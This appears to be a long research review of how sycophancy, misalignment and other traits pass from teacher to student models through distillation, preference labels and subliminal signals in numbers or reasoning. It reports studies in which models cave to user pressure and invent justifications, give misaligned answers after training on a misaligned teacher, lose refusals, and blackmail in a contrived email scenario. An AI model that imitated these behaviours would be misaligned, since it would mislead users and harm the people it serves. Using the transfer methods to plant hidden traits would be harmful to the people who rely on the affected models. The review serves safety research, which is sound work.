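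*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for the same OLMo 3 checkpoints. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study at first answered correctly, after which the user objected in one of 11 ways. OLMo 3 abandoned its answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about level through RL. In both studies, Tülu 3 caved slightly less after its preference stage. The results for OLMo 3 may differ because the studies applied different kinds of pressure. In Blank and colleagues' test, the user makes one short objection, sometimes just citing a textbook, an expert or research, and the model must reply with the answer alone. Preference training could make a model more likely to yield to one short objection while barely changing how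 often it yields to an escalating series, to which the SFT model already yielded 60% of the time.

### Reasoning models under repeated pressure

Real users often object more than once. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, in which a user presses a model for five turns. The model has to defend an assigned side in a debate, challenge a stereotype hidden in a question, or correct a false assumption. The table gives the average number of turns before the model gave way.

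| Scenario | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4.16 | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.97 |
| Stereotype | 1.99 | 2.72 | 1.23 | 2.31 |
| False assumption | 2.88 | 3.21 | 2.92 | 2.98 |

The reasoning model held out longer in every comparison. Reasoning models that did give way tended to do so gradually, after setting out arguments and context, while the chat models often accepted the user's assumption at once.

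Some results weaken the case that reasoning reduces sycophancy. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, lasted 4.90 turns in the debates, slightly longer than R1. Hong and colleagues also tried four other system prompts, and GPT-4o outlasted o3-mini on false assumptions with all four. One prompt, which instructed the model to reason as a third person called Andrew and to avoid sycophancy, raised DeepSeek-V3's score on stereotypes from 1.99 to 4.25, a gain about three times the gap between V3 and R1.

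The benchmark also rewards stubbornness. *FIGS* (2026), a later test, points out that SYCON Bench's user never gives a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignored all evidence would get a perfect score. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO to resist pressure accepted only 50.2% of a user's corrections when the user was right, compared with 73.3% for the model prompted to reason step by step.

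*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a newer comparison of six models including R1 and V3, found less benefit from reasoning. The reasoning models started with a weaker bias towards accepting statements as true (49.7% against 69.8%), but pressure increased this bias by almost the same amount in both groups (11.3 and 11.0 points). Reasoning models gave in to pressure in 17.3% of cases and the others in 21.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Under false pressure, accuracy fell by 6 points for R1 and 7 points for V3.

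Reasoning models are often sycophantic even when they reason at length about mathematics, where they should resist best because they can check a claim for themselves. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 competitions to produce 504 plausible but false statements, then asked ten models to prove them. GPT-5 produced a "proof" for 29.0%, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.2%, the highest. All ten models used their maximum reasoning budget, so the study can't show whether reasoning makes a model more or less sycophantic.

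Much of the variation in sycophancy was associated with skill. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. Across the ten models, the correlation between sycophancy and the share of original problems solved was −0.62. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) likewise found that more capable models were less sycophantic, but Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in more. A reasoning model is usually more capable than its chat counterpart. Depending on the test, this difference in skill could make it more or less sycophantic, which could be mistaken for an effect of the training method.

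### Does thinking step by step help, or does it supply excuses?

Prompted reasoning allows a cleaner test because the weights stay the same. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, with and without a wrong suggestion in the prompt. The table shows how often, in percent, a model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one.

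| Model | User's suggestion, direct | User's suggestion, step by step | Professor's suggestion, direct | Professor's suggestion, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

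Reasoning helped five models, in some cases a great deal, and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse. (The o3-mini row is a weaker test of reasoning, because that model reasons privately before it answers even when the prompt asks for a direct reply.)

Beigi and colleagues found almost the opposite. Prompting models with "Let's think step by step" lowered truthfulness in four of their six comparisons, by up to 6.4 points, and raised it by under 2 points in the other two. Older models can't fully explain the difference, since both studies included a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Beigi and colleagues argue that step-by-step prompting makes a model include the user's claim in its reasoning, whether the claim is right or wrong. That would also explain why the prompted models accepted so many valid corrections.

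Some newer models let the user turn reasoning on and off, which also makes it possible to compare the two modes with the same weights. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao both ways, with instructions not to be sycophantic. With reasoning on, Qwen and Doubao switched from a correct to an incorrect answer more often, and DeepSeek did so less often. All three switched from a correct answer to an uncertain one less often. Reasoning seems to have made the models more likely to commit to an answer, which helps only if the answer is correct. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning and found that the maximum amount replaced deference with correct answers.

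When reasoning doesn't stop a model from agreeing with the user, it tends to make the sycophancy harder to see. In Feng and colleagues' factual tasks, models that gave in often justified the suggested answer with calculation errors, invented facts or steps that did not follow. On questions of opinion, they left out the other side. Feng and colleagues also tracked which answer three open models favored internally as they reasoned. The favored answer shifted during the reasoning, so at least some of the text did more than justify a decision already made.

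*Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, a small study by the blogger haliseker, found the same kind of justification in two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Each model answered 52 moral dilemmas, and the user then took the opposite side. In 73% of the reversals, the model gave a new ethical argument for the user's position, such as replacing an appeal to the number of lives saved with one to individual rights, so someone reading only the second response would see a considered moral judgement. The models openly deferred to the user in only 15% of the reversals.

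### Does a student take on its teacher's rate?

A direct test would train identical students on reasoning traces from two teachers that differ in sycophancy, then compare the students. No published study seems to have done this. The closest is Blank and colleagues' work on DPO, where the teachers wrote ordinary responses instead of long reasoning.

DPO trains a model to favour a chosen response over a rejected one. For half of OLMo 3's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The reward that best explains such labels is

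$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_{\text{chosen model}}(y)}{p_{\text{rejected model}}(y)}$$

so training favours whatever the larger model does more often than the smaller one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic, and the logarithm of 22.5 is about 3.1. Training on these pairs gave a student that caved 35% of the time. Swapping the labels changes the sign to −3.1, and the student's rate fell to 0.6%. Over 15 pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

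The preference data did not openly favor agreement. A judge model found that 5.9% of the chosen responses endorsed the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. The result also differs from Sharma and colleagues' account, in which people reward agreement, because responses here were chosen only for coming from a larger model rather than a smaller one.

The most relevant result for trace distillation comes from a control in which Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on the chosen responses alone, with ordinary SFT. Sycophancy rose by less than 10 points, less than half the increase under DPO. Imitation can therefore make a student more sycophantic even when the text looks neutral, but much of the increase under DPO seems to come from the contrast with a less sycophantic model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that SFT on correct step-by-step answers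 can transfer a different disposition, the willingness to accept harm, which makes it more plausible that reasoning traces can transfer some sycophancy.

The student's own weights matter too. The two students in haliseker's study learned from the same 800,000 samples, but the Qwen student reversed its answer 31.2% of the time and the Llama student 11.9%. The two rates should be close if students just took on the rate of the model that wrote their text. The study did not test R1 or the models the students started from, so we can't tell whether distillation raised or lowered either rate.

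## Can a teacher pass on traits that its text does not show?

In the sycophancy experiments on OLMo 3, a student became more deferential after fine-tuning on a larger model's responses, even though a judge model found little open agreement with users in them. Those responses were ordinary prose, so the judge could have missed a slight bias toward agreeing with users. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used lists of numbers, which leave far less room for a slight bias.

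### Owls in a list of numbers

Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They took a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and told it in a system prompt that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued number sequences such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded every completion that broke a strict format, so no words remained.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the system prompt, on the remaining numbers. This was the student.
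5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the later journal version, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. The second group serves as a control because fine-tuning on numbers could by itself change which animal a model names.

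The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. A teacher with harmful tendencies also passed them on through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Neither reading examples from the data nor asking language models to classify them reliably revealed the trait. A model also couldn't identify the trait when it was given examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. This suggests that copying a teacher's text into a prompt is unlikely to pass on a trait.

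### Correct reasoning from a misaligned teacher

The experiment closest to trace distillation used reasoning about mathematics problems, and its teacher was a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Such training can make a model *misaligned* on subjects far from programming. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) gives endorsing AI dominance and extremist politics as examples.

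Cloud and colleagues had this teacher solve the problems step by step. They kept only the responses with a correct final answer and no misaligned content in the reasoning, and fine-tuned the original model on them. When asked open-ended questions unrelated to mathematics, this student gave misaligned answers, while students trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not.

DeepSeek also kept only correct traces. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this filter does not affect habits that are neutral to correctness. Cloud and colleagues also filtered out text that showed the trait, but some of the trait still reached the student.

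The students started from the same model and learned by the same method, so the difference between them must come from the teacher's disposition. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning did not make the control students misaligned. But the experiment had no RL-trained model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the risk is specific to distillation.

Alternatively, the traces may have contained a faint meaning that the filter missed. The best evidence against this comes from the number sequences. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, whereas a hidden meaning should have affected both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. English reasoning can carry more meaning than numbers, so this argument is weaker for the mathematics traces.

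R1 learned from traces written by a checkpoint that shared its base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so it could have inherited traits that the text does not show. The Qwen and Llama students started from other weights, so if this kind of transfer needs a shared base, it should have been much weaker for them.

The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in April 2026. It loosened the condition on the teacher and student, whose base models can now be the same or "behaviourally matched". *Subliminal Learning*, a summary from DAIR.AI's academy, reports that the *Nature* version also added replications on Google's Gemma models and an experiment in which small image classifiers passed on a trait despite starting from different weights. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and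 that the mechanism remains unclear.

### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If the teacher changes slightly and the student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs are used.

The derivation is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix that shows how each output on input $x$ responds to each weight. For a small change, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the student's weights by

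$$\Delta_S=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

The dot product of the two changes, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2\right]\ge 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's change was a gradient step towards some trait, such as naming owls, the student's step also moves the student towards that trait or leaves it where it was.

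For example, consider a model with two weights whose output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and training moves the teacher's weights by (0.2, 0.1). The student then trains on only one input, (1, 0), for which the teacher outputs 0.2 and the student outputs 0. With a learning rate of 1, the student's weights change by (0.2, 0). The dot product of the two weight changes is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.04, which is positive. The student's output on (1, 1), an input it was not trained on, rises from 0 to 0.2, closer to the teacher's 0.3.

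If the student had started at (0.5, 0) instead, its output on (1, 0) would be 0.5. Imitating the teacher would then update the student by (−0.3, 0), and the dot product would be −0.06. The student would match the teacher on that input while moving away from what the teacher had learned.

The same example shows that the theorem does not cover every behaviour. On the input (1, −3), training lowered the teacher's output by 0.1, but the student's update of (0.2, 0) raises its output by 0.2. The guarantee applies only to the trait that the teacher's update was a step towards. It also allows a dot product of zero. If the student were trained only on (1, −2), where the teacher's output has not changed, its update would be zero.

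The theorem leaves out several features of the language-model experiments:

- Real fine-tuning takes many steps, usually with an optimiser such as Adam that rescales the gradient for each weight.
- A teacher that loves owls because of a system prompt has no weight change at all, so it falls outside the theorem. The insecure-code teacher fits better, because fine-tuning made it misaligned.
- Filtering removes some of the teacher's responses, so the student no longer imitates its full output.
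- A dot product above zero may still be too small to change any answer.

Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a simple network, a classifier of handwritten digits with extra outputs that played no part in the classification. The student imitated only the teacher's extra outputs, on images that were not handwritten digits, and still learned to classify digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that, in a similar experiment, the alignment behind the theorem lasted over many steps and helped explain the transfer.

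The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for some transfer under its conditions, but not that it is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether it is necessary using Pythia-160M, a small open model. Some versions of the model began pretraining from the same random weights but saw the data in a different order. The researchers fine-tuned students on a teacher's numbers under many settings and counted the runs in which a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

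| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was far stronger when the teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, but some remained when the two models started from different random weights and saw their data in a different order. The last column covers only the successful runs, so it overstates the typical gain in the lower rows. Some pretraining checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, so the ability to pass on a preference developed separately from the ability to acquire one.

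### What in the numbers carries the trait?

An early explanation was that some tokens are *entangled*, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of a particular number. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, found that transfer does not require entanglement. It traces the effect to *divergence tokens*, the rare points in a text where teachers with different biases would predict different tokens. An owl-loving teacher might predict 412 where a cat-loving teacher would predict 87. Excluding these tokens from the loss removed most of the transfer. The paper also found that fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to produce transfer, and that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

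Divergence tokens show where the signal is but not how training on numbers makes a student prefer owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on *steering vectors*, fixed directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. They measured how the owl prompt changed the teacher's average activity, and how fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers changed the student's. The student's change became more closely aligned with the teacher's as training went on. In a student trained on neutral numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match.

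They then removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, with the owl prompt still in place, and nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they undid the student's change along its own vector after training, more than half of the learned preference disappeared. The vectors also predicted which traits would transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vector could not make the model name the animal, and none of those four transferred.

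On this account, adding the owl vector makes the model talk about owls and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of owls but leaves the shifted numbers. The student can fit those numbers by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. A different model represents owls differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't teach it an owl vector.

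In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) agree that the connection is specific to each model but dispute part of the mechanism. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried the bias through learned associations, such as a cat lover writing more nines because cats have nine lives. They tested only one noise scheme, so they treat the result as evidence that accidental structure in the weights matters, but not as proof that it is the main cause.

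Hadley and Gultepe also compared teachers biased by a steering vector with teachers biased by a prompt. Students of the steered teachers learned the vector, but students of the prompted teachers did not appear to, which conflicts with what Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found. A difference in how the studies built their vectors could explain the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe compared a request to talk about one animal with requests to talk about others, while Blank, Bhatia and colleagues measured the effect of the teacher's own prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, and this produced no reliable transfer, so the difference in vectors does not fully explain the disagreement.

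The signal that carries a trait may also vary between models. Tang and colleagues kept only the frequency of each number in a teacher's output and drew new numbers at random from those frequencies. These data retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. In some models, then, much of the signal is a preference for certain numbers, while in others it depends more on context.

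### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments did not update all of the student's weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The *rank* $r$ sets how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ scales its size. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

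In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. With a teacher that preferred wolves, the student named wolves 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, removed the effect. They suggest that a student whose weights can change in only a few directions fits the numbers through a change that also affects its animal preference, whereas a student with more directions available can learn the numbers separately.

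The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. The table shows how often (in percent) rank-8 students named wolves when the training and test system prompts matched and when they differed. One prompt introduced the model as Qwen, another as ChatGPT, and the third was empty.

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
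| Empty | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

A student that named wolves almost every time under the ChatGPT prompt hardly ever did so under the Qwen prompt. Where the prompts differ, the figures range from 12.9 to 18.8 and barely change with rank, so they probably reflect the model's ordinary preference under those prompts. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to tokens that appeared in both training and testing. When they switched off the LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, the preference largely disappeared.

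This sensitivity may explain some conflicting results. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many training examples, among other differences.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues support part of the LoRA claim. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer in any of the three models they tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also found that transfer required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Plain gradient descent failed in their runs because a few weights with very large gradients overwhelmed the signal.

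Tang and colleagues provide the most direct counterexample, having produced transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, although gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect, and calling the effect an artefact overstates the case. But their model was about 45 times smaller than the Qwen model and had not been through post-training. The published tests of full fine-tuning on larger chat models have so far been negative.

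The original GPT-4.1 results don't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not disclosed how its fine-tuning service works. The dispute matters for distilled reasoning models because a developer that trains on hundreds of thousands of traces may well update all the weights. Nief and colleagues also tested mainly preferences passed on through numbers, so their results may not apply to misalignment passed on through reasoning.

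### How much of a trait gets through?

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured transfer as a share of the change in the teacher. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by subtracting a "refusal" direction from its internal activity, and had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained one student on these answers and a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests and measured its *attack success rate*, the share that received an unsafe response. The transfer ratio is

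$$\tau=\frac{\text{student's rate}-\text{control student's rate}}{\text{altered teacher's rate}-\text{original teacher's rate}}$$

With the strongest alteration, the Qwen2.5 teacher's rate rose 88 points, from 4% to 92%. Its student reached 60%, which is 54 points above the control student's 6%. The ratio of these two differences is 54/88, or 0.61. The table gives the results for four strengths of alteration.

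| Strength | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, while the Qwen student became less safe along with its teacher. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training was more robust. The last Llama row is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's outputs were degenerate.

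These ratios may not measure subliminal transfer alone. The prompts were harmless, but Konig and colleagues filtered out only repetitive answers and failed generations. An altered teacher might write with fewer warnings, and a student could learn that directly from the text. They also did not test a random direction, so any disturbance to the teacher might produce part of the effect. Both students used LoRA at rank 16.

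### Does the student have to imitate the teacher's text?

If hidden traits could pass to a student only through imitation of the teacher's text, a developer could avoid them by having the student write its own. Askin and colleagues tested this by comparing SFT, on-policy distillation and *off-policy distillation*, using the same misaligned teacher and a student that shared its base model. In off-policy distillation, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in the teacher's responses. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the responses, and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had chosen.

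They first removed any misaligned responses from the teachers' text. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students then gave coherent but misaligned answers, averaged over four teachers. The original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers gave them 83.3% of the time.

| Method | Who writes the text | Everyday prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | 57.6% | 25.6% |
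| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On everyday prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT, even though the student was never trained on text the teacher wrote. On mathematics prompts, which are closer to typical reasoning data, the two methods passed on about the same amount. The choice of prompts made a bigger difference than the choice of method, since all three methods transferred much less misalignment through mathematics, even with about six times as many prompts.

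Askin and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation had only amplified a few bad responses that the student already wrote occasionally. They removed misaligned responses before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of the samples, but the student became as misaligned as it had without the filtering.

They also separated the model that wrote the text from the model that supplied the probabilities. One Qwen3-14B teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring and another on summaries of sports texts. Students trained on the medical teacher's probabilities gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when that teacher had also written the text and 51.7% when the sports teacher had written it. Students trained on the sports teacher's probabilities gave misaligned answers 12.8% to 16.4% of the time, whichever teacher wrote the text. Misalignment therefore depended far more on which model supplied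 the probabilities than on which model wrote the text. This fits Piskorz and colleagues' finding that forgetting hardly depended on which model wrote the text.

On-policy distillation can expose a trait more directly than filtered text does. In Tang and colleagues' version, the student continued web text that did not mention the target animal, but the teacher's probabilities covered the entire vocabulary. A teacher with a preference for bears ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely far more often than the original model did. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply but remained above zero, so most of the trait was visible in the teacher's probabilities even though the text did not show it.

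Preference labels contain much less information than text, but they can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen2.5-7B model wrote five number sequences per prompt, and a copy prompted to love cats judged them. For each prompt, the chosen sequence was the one whose probability rose most under the cat prompt, and the rejected sequence was the one whose probability rose least. DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9. SFT on the chosen sequences alone raised it by only 0.9. This resembles the sycophancy result from OLMo 3, where the contrast between chosen and rejected responses also had a larger effect than imitation.

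The effect was weak for pandas, and the scoring method favours transfer because it subtracts everything that the biased and neutral judges have in common. Ordinary preference labels would contain a fainter signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related technique that selects existing preference data agreeing with a prompted teacher, so it needs no new text or labels.

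*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* trained small Llama and Qwen models with GRPO and found that a judge's scores can pass its traits to the student. The judge was a copy of the student's base model with a favourite animal, and its score was the probability it gave to the student's invented syllables or numbers. The paper paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal, so the difference between the two runs isolated the effect of the judge's preference.

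Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, text type and animals, 17 showed clear transfer. The shifts in those 17 were small, with the relative probability of the two animals' names differing between the twin runs by about 2% to 18%. The animal that students actually named changed in only 2 of the 12 combinations tested for this, which could be chance. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed, the transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested.

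This experiment shows that RL alone does not prevent subliminal transfer, but it used an unusual reward, the probability that a judge assigned to a text. That reward is close to the signal used in on-policy distillation and contains more information than a grade out of ten. The kind of outcome RL that produced R1-Zero uses a rule that compares an answer with a reference. Such a rule has no traits, such as a preference for an animal, so none can be transferred through the reward.

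The effect also depended on how closely the judge was related to the student. None of the 46 combinations with judges from another model family showed clear transfer, and neither did any of 16 tests with larger judges, even when these came from the student's own family. The researchers then gave same-model judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers and had them score meaningless text. After 80 training steps on these scores, the students' preferences had clearly shifted in 6 of 12 combinations, 4 of them towards the judge's preference and 2 away from it.

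## What does a student inherit from the ordinary text of a teacher in another model family?

Number sequences rarely carry a trait between models that started from different weights. Ordinary text gives a student much more to learn from, such as tone, word choice and how a response handles an awkward request. Developers distil across model families, as DeepSeek did with its Qwen and Llama students, so traits that pass through ordinary text could reach many reasoning models.

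### Changing only the teacher

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why filtering training data often fails to remove unwanted behaviour. The team studied three habits that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT and that OLMo 3 did not:

- *Date confusion* means doubting that the year is really 2026. The team asked for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model expressed doubt in its reasoning or its reply.
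- *Blackmail* comes from a contrived test in which the model handles a company's email and finds evidence of an affair that it could use as leverage.
- *Negative emotion* is the distress a model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. A judge model rates the intensity from 0 to 10.

To find the source of each habit, the team took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and varied only the responses. One set kept OLMo's official responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set. The team then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set separately, so all the students started from the same weights.

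Whether students showed date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher. Both behaviors persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when the student learned from OLMo's official ones. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the students' scores also broadly tracked their teachers' scores. Pretraining and the choice of prompts cannot explain this, because both stayed the same throughout. However, the students expressed less doubt about the date than their teachers did, and they blackmailed more often.

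Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's own SFT prompts with OLMo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference after that. After training on the same OLMo data, the OLMo base model expressed much less negative emotion than the Gemini base model, so part of this tendency seems to come from pretraining.

OLMo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity to blackmail anyone, so its lack of blackmail may only reflect limited capability. But the Gemini student trained on OLMo 3's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and it was the least likely of them to blackmail someone when it did notice.

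Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash belong to one family but started from different weights, so the team treats the transfer between them as evidence against subliminal learning. This evidence is somewhat weak, because two Gemini models may still be "behaviourally matched", which could be enough for subliminal learning. The Kimi and GLM results avoid this problem, since those teachers come from other companies.

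### Teachers and students from different companies

In 2026, an independent researcher repeated parts of this work with open models, always pairing a teacher and a student from different companies. The researcher used LoRA to fine-tune each student on its teacher's responses to 20,000 prompts sampled from OLMo 3's SFT data.

In the negative-emotion experiment, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B, which is unusually prone to expressing negative emotion, and the student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The researcher removed every teacher response that a judge had rated 1 or higher out of 10 for negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 on the emotion test, more than a control student trained on responses from a Llama model. Most of its scores were low, though it occasionally wrote lines such as "My mind is going around the drain". This partly conflicts with the Gemini experiments, where the teacher hardly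 affected negative emotion. Both results could hold if an extreme teacher such as Gemma can increase a student's negative emotion while milder teachers have little effect on it.

The table gives the results for the other two traits.

| Trait | Teacher and its rate | Student's starting model | Before | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Nemotron 3 Super 120B (chat model) | 5% | 26% |
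| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | not given | 0–1% |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | at most 3% |
| False denials about China | Qwen3.5-9B, 44% | Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 35%, after filtering |

Blackmail passed to only one of the three students, Nemotron. The result was fairly stable across three separately trained copies, which blackmailed in 21% to 31% of runs. The Llama student was probably too small for the test, since almost half of its responses broke down into gibberish. It is harder to explain why the Qwen student didn't blackmail. The transcripts give little support to the idea that Nemotron's earlier chat training gave it skills that Qwen lacked, because both students engaged with the scenario and both used the email tool inconsistently.

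The researcher could not study date confusion, because none of the candidate teachers showed it on a short version of the test. Not even newer Gemini models showed it, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

Only the blackmail experiments used reasoning traces. The researcher switched reasoning off in the negative emotion and China experiments, so those results show what a student can inherit from a teacher's ordinary replies. A long chain of thought might transmit more because it gives the student more text to imitate, but the researcher did not compare replies with and without one.

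### Two opposite results on censorship

Censorship is a useful trait to track because it is common in some model families and rare in others. *R1dacted* (2025) presents a large set of prompts that DeepSeek-R1 refuses but other models answer, all on topics that are politically sensitive in China. In the open-model experiments, when the Qwen teacher was asked about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, it refused to answer or repeated state-media claims.

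The Llama student's 35% is surprising because the training data contained almost nothing about China. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples as sensitive, and the researcher removed them. The false denials must therefore have come from Qwen's responses on other subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that responses about politics in general may be responsible, which would make the transfer easier to explain.

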